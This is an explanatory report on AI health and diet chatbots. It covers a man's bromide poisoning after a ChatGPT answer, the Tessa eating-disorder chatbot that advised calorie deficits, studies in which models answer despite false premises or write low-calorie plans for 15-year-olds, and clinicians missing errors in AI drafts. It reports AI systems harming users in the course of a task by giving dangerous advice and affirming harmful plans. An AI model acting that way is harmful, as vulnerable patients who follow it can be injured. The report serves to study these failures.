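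The doctors tried to reproduce the advice by asking GPT-3.5 what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's later account, *Diagnostic dilemma*, describes the doctors' question as being about removing chloride from the diet, which would make the answer much worse but does not match the wording in the case report. According to Al-Sibai, the news site 404 Media put the doctors' question to ChatGPT in August 2025. The answer again included sodium bromide without a warning, but it also included a request for context.

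It is also uncertain whether the man would have come to harm without ChatGPT. He already distilled his own water and followed an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet, and he was short of vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. The psychiatrist Sharon Packer argues in *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that any psychiatrist would ask about earlier paranoia or an unhealthy fixation on pure food. She also describes bromide poisonings unrelated to AI, including one in a man with diabetes who drank six or seven bottles of a bromide-containing stomach remedy a day. Still, sodium bromide is an obscure choice for someone looking for a healthier salt, so ChatGPT may well have given the man the idea, even if his habits made him unusually willing to try it.

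### A chemistry answer used as diet advice

Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical processes and cleaning products, so a chemist could use the answer that the doctors received. Someone who followed it when planning meals could be poisoned. Unlike potassium-based salt substitutes, which are sold as food, sodium bromide should not be used in food.

A dietitian would have asked the man why he wanted to avoid chloride, and his answer would have revealed his mistake. He had found no advice on cutting chloride and took this for a gap in the research, but the body needs chloride, and people usually eat less salt to reduce their sodium. A chatbot can ask the same question, but it should do so before it names a substitute. In 404 Media's test, the chatbot asked for context in the same reply as its dangerous suggestion, so a user in a hurry could have stopped reading and ordered the chemical.

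Most people who ask about chemicals don't intend to eat them, so asking about their purpose would usually inconvenience them needlessly. A short warning that bromide salts are unsafe to eat would be a less disruptive safeguard, even for a chemist, and it would work even if the model misjudged the purpose of the question.

OpenAI responded to the case by pointing to its terms and saying that ChatGPT is "not intended for use in the treatment of any health condition", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning*. It added that it had trained its systems to encourage people to seek professional guidance. The terms would probably not have deterred this man, who was not treating a condition and thought of himself as healthy. OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT Health, a version for health and wellness, which makes it harder to argue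 that people should not rely on the chatbot for such advice. Its position has otherwise changed little. When a Florida man sued in July 2026, alleging that the chatbot had discouraged him from seeking care before a life-threatening blood clot, a spokesperson said that ChatGPT "is not a doctor", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026).

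### Newer models and mistaken questions

Newer models are better at noticing a false assumption in a patient's question, but they often answer the question anyway. For *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) collected 1,103 questions from an online medical forum where a clinician had responded by correcting the patient's assumptions instead of answering directly. They gave 100 of these to five models. GPT-5 corrected at least one false assumption in 88% of its answers, but in 73% it still provided what the patient had asked for. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 78% and 60%.

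In one example, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin and has a red, injured toe asks how to remove a splinter. She needs urgent care because foot infections can spread quickly in people with diabetes. GPT-5's answer included a warning not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, followed by instructions for removing it. The physicians on the team also examined ten GPT-5 answers that corrected a mistake. In three, the correction took up no more than 5% of the text.

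Even when told which assumptions were false, Claude Opus 4.5 still went along with them in 33% of cases and GPT-5 in 60%. A model might therefore say that bromide is toxic and then explain how much to use.

These percentages do not apply to health questions in general, because every question in the test contained a mistake. The scoring was also strict, since an answer that urged the woman to see a doctor would still fail if it described how to remove the splinter. Both models date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on late-2026 models. Repeating the bromide question would now reveal little, because newer models have probably learned from news coverage of this case. A better test would use less well-known chemicals that could in theory replace a food ingredient but are unsafe to eat.

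### Who could have caught it

No clinician supervised the man's use of ChatGPT. Review by a clinician could have prevented the poisoning, because almost any doctor or dietitian would reject a plan to eat sodium bromide. But the reviewer would have needed to know that the question was about food. A clinician who saw only "what can chloride be replaced with?" might have approved an answer that was correct as chemistry.

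A system that monitored him and alerted a clinician to problems would have had about three months to catch the poisoning. An AI coach that read his food diary could have alerted a clinician to an ingredient missing from its food database. A message after two weeks asking how he felt might have revealed his tiredness or unsteadiness, if they had started by then. The usual alerts for glucose, weight or blood pressure would probably have missed the problem. A routine blood test could have made the problem worse, because a clinician who took the high chloride reading as accurate might have told him to eat even less salt.

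An accountable director would probably not have seen this man's conversation in time. After the first poisoning, a director could have protected later users by having developers add a warning about bromide and test similar questions, but only if someone had reported the injury. This man did not mention ChatGPT until he had been in hospital for days. Eichenberger and colleagues advise clinicians to consider AI when they ask where patients get their health information.

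### One poisoning among millions of answers

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) estimated how often chatbots give dangerous advice by putting 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written each answer judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe, compared with 13% for Llama and almost 14% for GPT-4o. The most common fault was not asking for information that would have changed the advice, which apparently also happened when the man asked about salt.

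"Unsafe" meant an answer could harm someone who followed it, not that it had harmed anyone. One criticised answer recommended eating 500 to 750 fewer kcal a day to lose weight. Many adults with obesity can safely do that, but the chatbot had not checked whether the user was a child or a small woman. Only one physician graded each question, and about two-thirds of the questions concerned children or women's health, including pregnancy and breastfeeding. The rates could be quite different for diet questions from people with diabetes, and the four models are now old.

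Draelos and colleagues estimate that even a 5% rate of unsafe answers would mean over 2 million of them a month in the United States. The number of injuries depends on how many people act on the advice and how often it hurts them. If one unsafe answer in 10,000 put someone in hospital, there would be more than 200 admissions a month, compared with about two if it were one in a million. A single published poisoning is compatible with either figure, because doctors write up only a few of the cases they see and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

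In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose a reporting system like the one for drug side effects. Users would have a right to retrieve their health conversations and show them to a clinician, and companies would have to give independent researchers access to their systems. Such reports could reveal that several people had made the same dangerous swap, which one hospital would be unlikely to discover alone. But only the companies have the records needed to calculate a rate of injury from these reports.

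## An eating-disorder chatbot that gave weight-loss advice

Eating-disorder specialists wrote the original replies for Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent these illnesses. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Later that year Cass, the company that ran the software, added a feature that could write new answers. NEDA withdrew the chatbot in May 2023, after users reported that it had advised them to count calories and lose weight. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse, although many people with type 2 diabetes or high blood pressure get similar advice from their doctors.

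### The scripted programme

Tessa led users through Body Positive, a course of eight short conversations on topics such as advertising, exercise, critical comments and bingeing. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) adapted it from an older online course, as they describe in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*. The older course worked better when a human moderator encouraged users, but moderators cost too much to provide to large numbers of people.

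*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021) reports a randomised trial of the scripted version, in which 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder either used the chatbot or joined a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen further in the chatbot group, by a small margin of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were about twice as high in that group (odds ratio 2.13, 95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Depression, anxiety and the wish to match a thin ideal changed no more than in the control group. Because the women on the waiting list had no programme, some of the benefit may have come from taking part in any programme. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, recommend comparing such chatbots with one that covers an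 unrelated subject.

Even prewritten replies could praise harmful statements. When the chatbot asked for a small healthy-eating goal, one user answered "Don't eat", and the reply congratulated the user on the hard work. Another user, who felt best about their body "when I was underweight and could see my bones", also received praise. Chan and colleagues found these exchanges by reading transcripts every month. Seven reviewers read 52,129 user comments in no more than 60 hours over six months, and the team replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. This made the replies less harmful, but they still did not address the user's plan not to eat.

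Tessa used an algorithm to judge whether a comment was positive or negative, and Sharp, Torous and West argue that it was therefore never truly rule-based. But the algorithm only selected among replies that people had written, so a clinician could read everything the chatbot might send. That became impossible once the software could write its own answers.

### The complaints and the withdrawal

The first known complaint came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity. The chatbot had advised her to choose fruit over an "unhealthy snack like a bag of chips", according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Cass removed the wording after NEDA forwarded screenshots.

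NEDA was meanwhile preparing to close its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently unionised. In March 2023 its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told volunteers that the charity would move towards Tessa as a "fully automated resource". NEDA said callers in crisis needed more than its workers were equipped to give, and that people waited nearly a week for information, according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*. Thompson later said the decisions about the helpline and the chatbot were separate, and that NEDA never meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection.

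In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Its replies moved from healthy eating to weight loss, advising her to lose 1 to 2 pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 kcal a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 kcal. She also reported being advised to buy a tool for measuring skin folds. When the psychologist Alexis Conason told the chatbot that she hated her body, it gave her advice about losing weight in a healthy and sustainable way.

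NEDA first dismissed Maxwell's claims and later deleted its denial, according to *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023). NEDA took Tessa offline on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent screenshots. Some users said the replies would have derailed their recovery, but the news reports do not document an injury.

### Three accounts of the change

NEDA, Cass and the researchers who designed Tessa gave different explanations. They gave most of them to the US broadcaster NPR, whose report WYSU republished, and to TheWrap for *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*.

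| Point in dispute | NEDA | Cass | The designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Tessa could say | Cass had agreed to "zero opportunity for generative programming" | A 2022 upgrade added generated answers, as the contract allowed | Only prewritten replies |
| Whether NEDA knew | Nobody told it, and it would have refused | The change was part of NEDA's contract | No account reported |
| The snack advice of October 2022 | It passed on the complaint | The text was prewritten, not generated | Their team did not write it |
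| A faulty answer in early 2023 | Thompson did not know which case Cass meant | NEDA reported a generated answer, and Cass dealt with it at once | No account reported |

The first two disagreements may be narrower than they look, because a contract can allow a company to upgrade its software without anyone at the charity realising what the upgrade does. Cass's explanation changed. Thompson initially quoted its chief executive, Michiel Rauws, as unable to explain how a "closed system" had produced the advice, but Rauws later described the generative feature as a deliberate upgrade. NEDA at first blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, although Maxwell's opening question was ordinary.

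If Rauws is right about the early 2023 incident, both organisations had evidence of unscripted answers months before Maxwell's conversation. According to Futurism's account of a *Wall Street Journal* report, Rauws also defended the upgraded chatbot, saying it usually performed well, gave disclaimers and encouraged users to consult a healthcare provider. A disclaimer offers little protection when the chatbot then recommends a calorie deficit. The Daily Beast's *Eating Disorder Group Unaware of Chatbot’s AI Upgrade Before It Went Rogue*, a summary of the same report, adds that some users received diet advice even after disclosing an eating disorder.

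### How ordinary advice becomes dangerous

Tessa's figures follow a common rule of thumb that a pound of body fat stores about 3,500 kcal:

500 kcal × 7 days = 3,500 kcal, or about 1 pound a week

1,000 kcal × 7 days = 7,000 kcal, or about 2 pounds a week

The lower figure could suit an adult with obesity and type 2 diabetes. The upper figure would have a woman who burns 1,900 kcal a day eating 900, which is too little for most people without medical supervision.

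Someone with anorexia may try to eat less than any calorie limit they are given, and may see a weekly weigh-in as a failure unless they have lost weight. In bulimia and binge-eating disorder, strict rules often lead to hunger, a binge, guilt and then stricter rules. Prolonged restriction can weaken bones and disturb the heart's rhythm.

People with eating disorders often see restriction as progress towards a goal, not as a symptom, so their requests for diet help can be sincere and look normal. Suppose two women with a body mass index of 31 ask an AI coach for a weight-loss plan. One has never dieted, and the other has lost 20 kg in four months by skipping meals and vomiting. The coach would give both the same calorie deficit based on their height and weight, and it might congratulate the second woman on her progress.

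Asking about a diagnosis would miss many of these people. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that eating disorders affect about 8% of women in Western countries and that fewer than 20% of those who develop one receive treatment. Diabetes adds a complication because many patients count carbohydrates as part of their care. Some people with type 1 diabetes also skip insulin to lose weight, which can cause ketoacidosis. A clinician may need to decide which numbers such a patient must track and which the software should hide.

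### Diet plans for 15-year-olds

Restrictive diets are particularly risky for teenagers because they are still growing and eating disorders often begin at this age. In a Bulgarian survey of 315 students aged 15 to 19, 31% used the internet, including ChatGPT, to learn about healthy eating. A quarter wanted to be thinner, and 10.5% reported using unhealthy ways to control their weight, such as vomiting or taking laxatives. Bilen, Kalkan and Yılmaz Önal cite the survey in *Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* (2026) as a reason to test what chatbots offer this age group.

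They invented four 15-year-olds, a boy and a girl with overweight and a boy and a girl with obesity. They gave the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Chat and Perplexity each teenager's age, sex, height and weight and asked in Turkish for a three-day weight-loss plan. The chatbots produced 60 days of menus in all. The researchers entered the foods into nutrition software and compared the totals with a one-day menu that a dietitian had written for each teenager.

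| Nutrient | Average shortfall in the AI menus | Share of energy, AI menus | Share of energy, dietitian's menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 695 kcal | – | – |
| Carbohydrate | 115 g | 32–36% | 44–46% |
| Protein | 20 g | 21.5–23.7% | 18–20% |
| Fat | 16 g | 41.5–44.5% | 36–37% |

Carbohydrate accounts for about two-thirds of the missing energy. The menus had a higher percentage of protein than the dietitian's but fewer grams, because they contained less food overall. The paper's discussion mixes up percentage and grams, and wrongly reports a 19.9 g increase in protein.

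The dietitian's method shows how large the energy gap is. For the teenagers with overweight, the dietitian did not subtract calories for weight loss, but calculated their needs from an ideal weight for their age and height. The girl is 162 cm tall and weighs 67 kg. If her ideal weight is about 53 kg, the calculation is:

(12.2 × 53) + 746 = 1,393 kcal at rest

1,393 × 1.55 = 2,159 kcal a day, plus a little for growth

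By the same formula, she uses about 2,420 kcal at her actual weight, so the dietitian's target is already a mild reduction. A menu 695 kcal below that target would supply about 1,460 kcal, almost 1,000 less than she uses. For the teenagers with obesity, the dietitian subtracted only about 500 kcal.

Part of the gap arose because the chatbots accepted the user's goal of losing weight, whereas the dietitian's aim for a growing teenager with overweight was to hold weight steady or slow the gain. The chatbots should have questioned the user's goal before listing any meals.

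The amounts of vitamins and minerals varied between chatbots. The menus came close to the dietitian's for several B vitamins but differed widely for iron and zinc. ChatGPT's and Gemini's menus for boys, for example, exceeded the reference for vitamin C, calcium and phosphorus, so the results do not show a shortage of every nutrient.

The dietitian's menus are also an imperfect standard, because they came from one person and their fat content slightly exceeded the study's own 25–35% range. The AI menus varied widely too, with 95% expected to contain between 1,473 kcal less and 82 kcal more than the dietitian's. But they tended to have too few calories, like the adult menus described earlier, and a gap of this size matters more during growth. No teenager followed the plans, but an outside expert warned in Science News Explores' *AI may be giving teens bad diet advice* that very low-calorie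 diets like these could raise the risk of disordered eating.

### How newer chatbots respond to warning signs

Current language models can recognise an eating disorder when asked to assess a case. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* (Linardon, 2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT-5.4 identified a restrictive eating disorder in 90% to 100% of its answers, whether the patient's weight was low, average or high. Between 16% and 47% of clinicians had done so.

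In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) put 97 real questions from an online eating-disorder forum to three models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. A typical question, in paraphrase, came from someone close to their "UGW" (ultimate goal weight) who wanted to lose 20 pounds in a month. One of the researchers, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, had helped lead the team that designed the Tessa chatbot.

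Claude graded each answer for seven kinds of harm, giving two points for low risk, one for medium and none for high. An answer with five low ratings, one medium and one high would score 11 out of 14, or 79%. The models answered each question alone and then with 16 short user profiles. High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a profile. Scores rose by 10 to 14 percentage points when a profile mentioned an eating disorder, so the models could give safer advice but often didn't unless they were told about the disorder.

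Answers to users with a low body mass index scored about 15 points higher for safety with GLM and Gemma, and 25 points higher with Qwen, than answers to the same questions from users with a high one. This gap matters for diabetes and blood-pressure programmes, since many of their users have a high body mass index. Women and White users also received safer answers, though those gaps were mostly below five points. Claude graded the answers with the user profiles included, so bias in its grading could have widened or narrowed the gaps. A clinician who checked a sample gave the same rating as Claude 74% of the time. When they disagreed, Claude more often underestimated the risk.

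An earlier test, *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), also found that models complied with direct requests for extreme diets. It used 11,712 prompts and three small models from 2024. When the user mentioned no illness but made a restrictive request, such as for a plan of no more than 1,000 kcal, the models gave advice in 84% to 100% of cases. A clinician judged 71% of a sample of those answers unsafe. One model, Qwen, was more compliant when prompts claimed professional authority.

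The study's refusal figures are less reliable. By its automatic count, Qwen refused 70% of the prompts that combined a risky context with a risky request, yet the clinician found no refusals among 22 answers to such prompts. Refusal is also a crude measure of safety. In one prompt, a person with anorexia asks whether they can eat butter, and a gentle yes might help more than a refusal.

Leading commercial models seem to handle obvious danger better than hints of it. In May 2026 the company Mpathic published tests of six of them in longer conversations that clinicians had designed. All six missed some subtle signs of eating disorders, such as food restriction presented as discipline or fitness, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Mpathic benefits from showing that this problem exists because it sells AI companies advice on it, but its results agree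 with those of Wang and colleagues.

Generated replies can also help some people. Linardon describes a trial of Therabot, a generative mental health chatbot, that included people at high risk of an eating disorder. Over eight weeks, weight concerns fell more among participants who used Therabot than among those on a waiting list. This result does not apply to a diet coach, which has a different purpose.

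### Screening, calorie limits and age checks

A coach could screen users with a short questionnaire before it sets a calorie target or asks for a weigh-in. The questionnaire Chan and colleagues used detects about 90% of people with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder, in which people vomit or misuse laxatives without bingeing. When screening for a mild form of binge-eating disorder, it also wrongly flags about 22 in 100 people who do not have it. Rejecting everyone it flags would turn away many people who could safely use the service, so a conversation with a clinician is a better next step.

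Screening once is not enough, because an eating disorder can develop during a diet. A coach could repeat the questions and alert a clinician to rapid weight loss, skipped meals or several weigh-ins a day. It must also act on the answers, since Tessa reportedly gave diet advice to users who had disclosed an eating disorder.

Minimum calorie limits are easier to enforce, since ordinary software can add up a menu's calories and block it if the total is too low. A minimum of 1,200 kcal would block the 1,000 kcal plans that Pucci and colleagues requested, but it would allow the 1,460 kcal menu for the 15-year-old girl and would not have stopped Tessa's advice to stay below 2,000 kcal. The minimum therefore has to depend on age, size and health. It also cannot prevent someone from eating only half of the planned food.

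Age checks often rely on what users enter. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, but as of March 2026 users reported their own age, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). In the study by Bilen and colleagues, the requests stated that the user was 15, and all five chatbots, including Claude, still wrote weight-loss plans. Responding to an age given in the conversation would be a simple improvement, but it would not help adults with eating disorders or teenagers who lie about their age.

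### Reviewing the software after every change

The Tessa trial tested prewritten replies, so its results no longer applied once Cass added generated ones. Chan and colleagues had warned a year before the withdrawal that transcripts need regular review even after a programme is final, because changes can introduce new faults. They had seen this happen when a new reminder stopped users from opting out of messages.

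Reading transcripts works less well for a generative chatbot, because correcting one answer does not fix later ones. Clinicians therefore need to test a new version before release, using questions with hidden signs of an eating disorder as well as open disclosures. They should repeat each question, since answers vary, and continue some conversations for many turns. Some developers avoid the problem by using scripted responses, as Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) did in *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*.

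A health organisation that buys a chatbot can require notice of any change that affects what patients read, and can reserve the right to refuse it. It also needs a way to return to the previous version. The contract should cover the supplier's own suppliers too, because a coaching company may rent its language model from another firm. Axios notes that developers constantly update these models in ways that can change their answers. Unless the coaching company keeps to one version of the model, its advice could change without anyone there editing the product.

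## Whether clinicians catch errors in AI-written advice

Prior review by a clinician works only if the clinician notices the dangerous advice. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 by asking 20 primary care doctors to edit a language model's draft replies to patients. Four of the 18 drafts contained serious errors. The doctors missed two-thirds of these errors on average, and only one corrected all four. The closest experiment with nutritionists measured how quickly they worked from AI-written diet plans and how experts rated the results, but not how many errors the nutritionists caught.

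### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

The doctors came from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. They answered typical messages from a patient portal, the secure website through which patients write to their clinic. The patients were fictitious, and the doctors could change each draft before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

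- a mistake in the name of a medicine;
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- advice about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged, and at least four others edited it but left the error in. A record showing that a clinician edited a plan is therefore weak evidence that the clinician checked it.

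The doctors liked the drafts. In a survey afterwards, 95% called them helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% believed they were safe to use.

With only 20 doctors, the percentages are rough. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true rate could be from about 41% to 85%. Doctors may also take less care when no real patient is at risk. The simulation had no group that answered the same messages without drafts, so some of these doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis anyway. The results show that a doctor's approval is an unreliable safeguard, but they don't show that the drafts made doctors more likely to miss errors.

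The ketoacidosis case is relevant to diet coaching because a very-low-carbohydrate diet can cause the same condition in someone taking an SGLT2 inhibitor. If a draft attributed the symptoms to a stomach bug, the clinician would have to reject a plausible explanation and think of a rarer one to catch the error.

### How doctors use drafts in real clinics

Doctors seem to trust AI drafts less when the patients are real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those they sent. Many doctors felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

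*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a live study by Tai-Seale and colleagues, who examined 10,679 replies from primary care. Doctors with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading, took just as long to reply and sent longer messages. In the examples, the doctors kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance.

Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026). The AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context and could sometimes add to the editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

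The frequent editing is somewhat reassuring, but these studies do not show how many dangerous errors reached patients. They also suggest that careful review takes up much of the time that AI drafting saves. A service that promises thorough checks and large time savings should have to show that it can deliver both at once.

### Tests with diet and exercise plans

A dietitian might catch more errors in a meal plan than the doctors did in their messages, because planning diets is a dietitian's main job, while doctors often answer messages between appointments. But a week of meals contains dozens of foods and portions, and a model's nutrient totals can be wrong, as the potassium totals often were in the dialysis menus. To catch that error, a reviewer would have to enter the foods into nutrition software.

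The developers of *Med-Diet*, the system that supplies a language model with dietary guidelines, had two registered nutritionists plan diets for nine real patients, once alone and once by revising the system's drafts, a week apart. Three clinical experts scored the finished plans from 1 to 5.

| Result | Nutritionists alone | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per plan | 17.5 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
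| Accuracy | 3.19 | 3.96 |
| Personalisation | 3.15 | 3.81 |
| Safety | 3.43 | 3.67 |
| Nutritional balance | 3.59 | 3.52 |

The gains in speed, accuracy and personalisation were statistically significant, but the small gain in safety was not. The nutritionists planned for the same patients twice, so if they worked alone first, familiarity with the cases could explain part of the improvement. Agreement between the experts who rated the system's plans in the main part of the study was also low, at 0.29 for common diseases and 0.12 for complex cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

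More importantly for prior review, the researchers planted no errors in the drafts and did not count the mistakes that the nutritionists corrected. The experiment suggests that drafts can help a nutritionist write a better plan, but it does not show whether the nutritionist would stop a dangerous one.

The three experts in Choi and colleagues' study hardly agreed on which exercise plans were better. Clinicians rejected some plans from FITTER, the rule-checked exercise system, but nobody had established which plans were unsafe, so we cannot tell how many they should have rejected.

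A reviewer also needs to see the patient's data. In *COACH meets QUORUM*, Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that gives lifestyle advice based on the digital diaries of people who have or have had cancer. Six specialists in cancer information rated the correctness of its advice at 4.02 out of 5. For privacy reasons they did not see the diaries, and the researchers asked them to judge only the general health information. Two developers then compared 66 of the model's claims about users with the diary entries and found that 21% were inconsistent.

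A clinician in the specialists' position could approve sensible advice about exercise and fatigue for someone whose diary showed no fatigue. Similarly, a reviewer who saw a low-potassium menu but not the blood results could approve it for someone it didn't suit.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that it leads people to overlook problems the system did not flag and to act on wrong advice. The strength of the bias appears to vary with the task, the design of the screen and whether the person is accountable for the result.

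Clinicians were missing software errors before language models existed. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from software that interprets electrocardiograms in a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots. In another study, radiologists misclassified mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

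*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that the fluent explanations language models add make advice seem more credible. Salon's *The promise and peril of ChatGPT diet plans* (2024) reports that only 5 of 67 experts confidently picked out ChatGPT's diet plan, citing its broad coverage and some unusual recommendations. Another 24 chose correctly after first saying they could not tell. The result shows that a plan's polish is a poor guide to how it was produced, though recognising the author is a different task from finding an error.

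Clinicians' trust in AI grows as they read good drafts, which can lead them to miss bad ones. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant about the four faulty ones. A diet coach based on a leading model would make serious errors less often. If 6% of its plans were dangerous, a dietitian who read 18 plans a day would see about one dangerous one a day. Better models therefore make fewer errors, but reviewers may be more likely to miss those that remain.

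Time pressure also contributes to missed errors. Biro and colleagues list workload and burnout among the possible causes, though they did not test them separately. A tired clinician can approve a plan in seconds, but to reject it they have to find the fault and write a better plan.

Omissions are hard to notice because the draft may contain no wrong statement to correct. The drafts about the blood clot and the sick child read like good replies to patients with minor complaints. A reviewer could find the fault only by rereading the patient's message and considering what a good answer would contain. But most doctors also missed errors that were visible in the text, namely the wrong medicine name and the outdated vaccine guidance. Better training in spotting omissions would therefore solve only part of the problem.

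### Checklists and safety flags

A checklist can turn an omission into a question with a visible answer. For the 46-year-old woman with obesity and kidney disease who takes losartan, a reviewer's list might include:

- Do the listed foods, when entered into nutrition software, supply 37 to 53 g of protein and 1,668 to 1,868 kcal a day?
- Does the plan tell her to avoid potassium-based salt substitutes?
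- Does it call for a potassium blood test?
- Does it account for every drug in her record?
- Did the model have her latest kidney results when it wrote the plan?

A reviewer who has to answer the second question will probably notice that the plan does not mention salt substitutes, while one who only reads the menu and finds it sensible may not. Yes-or-no questions can also be quicker, as in the exercise-plan pilot Lee described, though that pilot does not show that clinicians would catch more errors in daily work.

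Göz and colleagues advise dietitians to concentrate on conflicts between diets and on kidney patients' targets. This makes sense for energy and protein, since 92% of the plans flagged for missed targets were for kidney patients. It is riskier as a general rule, because about half of the plans with clinical hazards were for people without kidney disease. A dietitian who checked only kidney cases closely could miss a forbidden food or a drug interaction in another patient's plan.

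Checklists also cover only the dangers their writers foresaw, and few would have included a question about sodium bromide. A final open question, such as whether the plan contains anything this patient should not eat or do, lets the clinician use their own judgement.

Scoring can hide a danger even after a reviewer has found it. Suppose a plan scores 5 out of 5 for clarity, practicality, nutritional balance and personalisation, but 1 for safety:

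(5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 5 = 4.2

A service that accepts plans with an average score of at least 4 would send this one to the patient. Ruíz Núñez (2026), in *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, proposes critical safety flags to prevent this. A flag blocks a plan even if it scores well for communication or usefulness. The proposal concerns people with cancer, for whom a restrictive diet or a fast can worsen malnutrition, but the same rule would suit people with kidney disease or a history of anorexia.

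Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, apply a similar rule to whole systems. If a test reveals a credible severe failure with no effective safeguard, the developer should restrict that use, find the cause and test again, whatever the average score. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators*, a study of diet plans for a hormonal disorder, found that even the higher-scoring models carried some risk. All six plans from the lowest-scoring model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, contained too little energy by the study's criteria.

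Neither framework has yet been validated. A veto also depends on a sound definition of danger, and the AI judges in the conflict study often disagreed about what counted as dangerous. If the definition is so broad that software withholds every plan that mentions fasting, patients who could fast safely lose help and clinicians have more cases to review. Xu and colleagues therefore want tests to count unnecessary refusals as well as missed dangers.

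### The workload of reviewing 500 plans

Suppose an AI coach writes 500 weekly meal plans, of which 30 are dangerous. A dietitian could read them all for three minutes each:

500 × 3 minutes = 1,500 minutes, or 25 hours

Alternatively, an automatic filter could check the plans first. If it catches 24 of the 30 dangerous plans and raises 16 false alarms, the dietitian has 40 plans to review and can spend 10 minutes on each:

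40 × 10 minutes = 400 minutes, or 6 hours 40 minutes

The filter misses six dangerous plans, and those reach patients unseen. Whether this is better than reading everything depends on how many errors the dietitian notices:

| Method | Clinician's time | Dangerous plans stopped | Dangerous plans sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read all 500, notice one danger in three | 25 hours | 10 | 20 |
| Read all 500, notice four in five | 25 hours | 24 | 6 |
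| Read the 40 flagged plans, notice every danger | 6 hours 40 minutes | 24 | 6 |
| Read the 40 flagged plans, notice one danger in three | 6 hours 40 minutes | 8 | 22 |

Doctors in the simulation corrected roughly one in three errors. If dietitians did no better on plans that the filter had flagged, slightly more of the dangerous plans would get through than if they read every plan. To stop more than 10 dangerous plans, the dietitians would have to notice at least 11 of the 24 that the filter flagged, or 46%.

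Clinicians would probably catch errors more reliably if they reviewed only the plans flagged by a filter. Of the 40 flagged plans, 24 (60%) are dangerous, compared with 6% of the full set, so the reviewer has more reason to expect a fault. The reviewer also has more than three times as long to find it. The flag can include the suspected problem, such as a protein target above the kidney limit. But a dietitian who comes to rely on the filter may stop looking for problems it hasn't flagged.

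Three minutes per plan is also optimistic. The nutritionists in the *Med-Diet* experiment took an average of 12.8 minutes to read a patient's record and revise a draft. At that pace, 500 plans would take about 107 hours, roughly a week's work for three dietitians. A clinic that assigned one person to this job would be asking them to approve plans without checking them properly.

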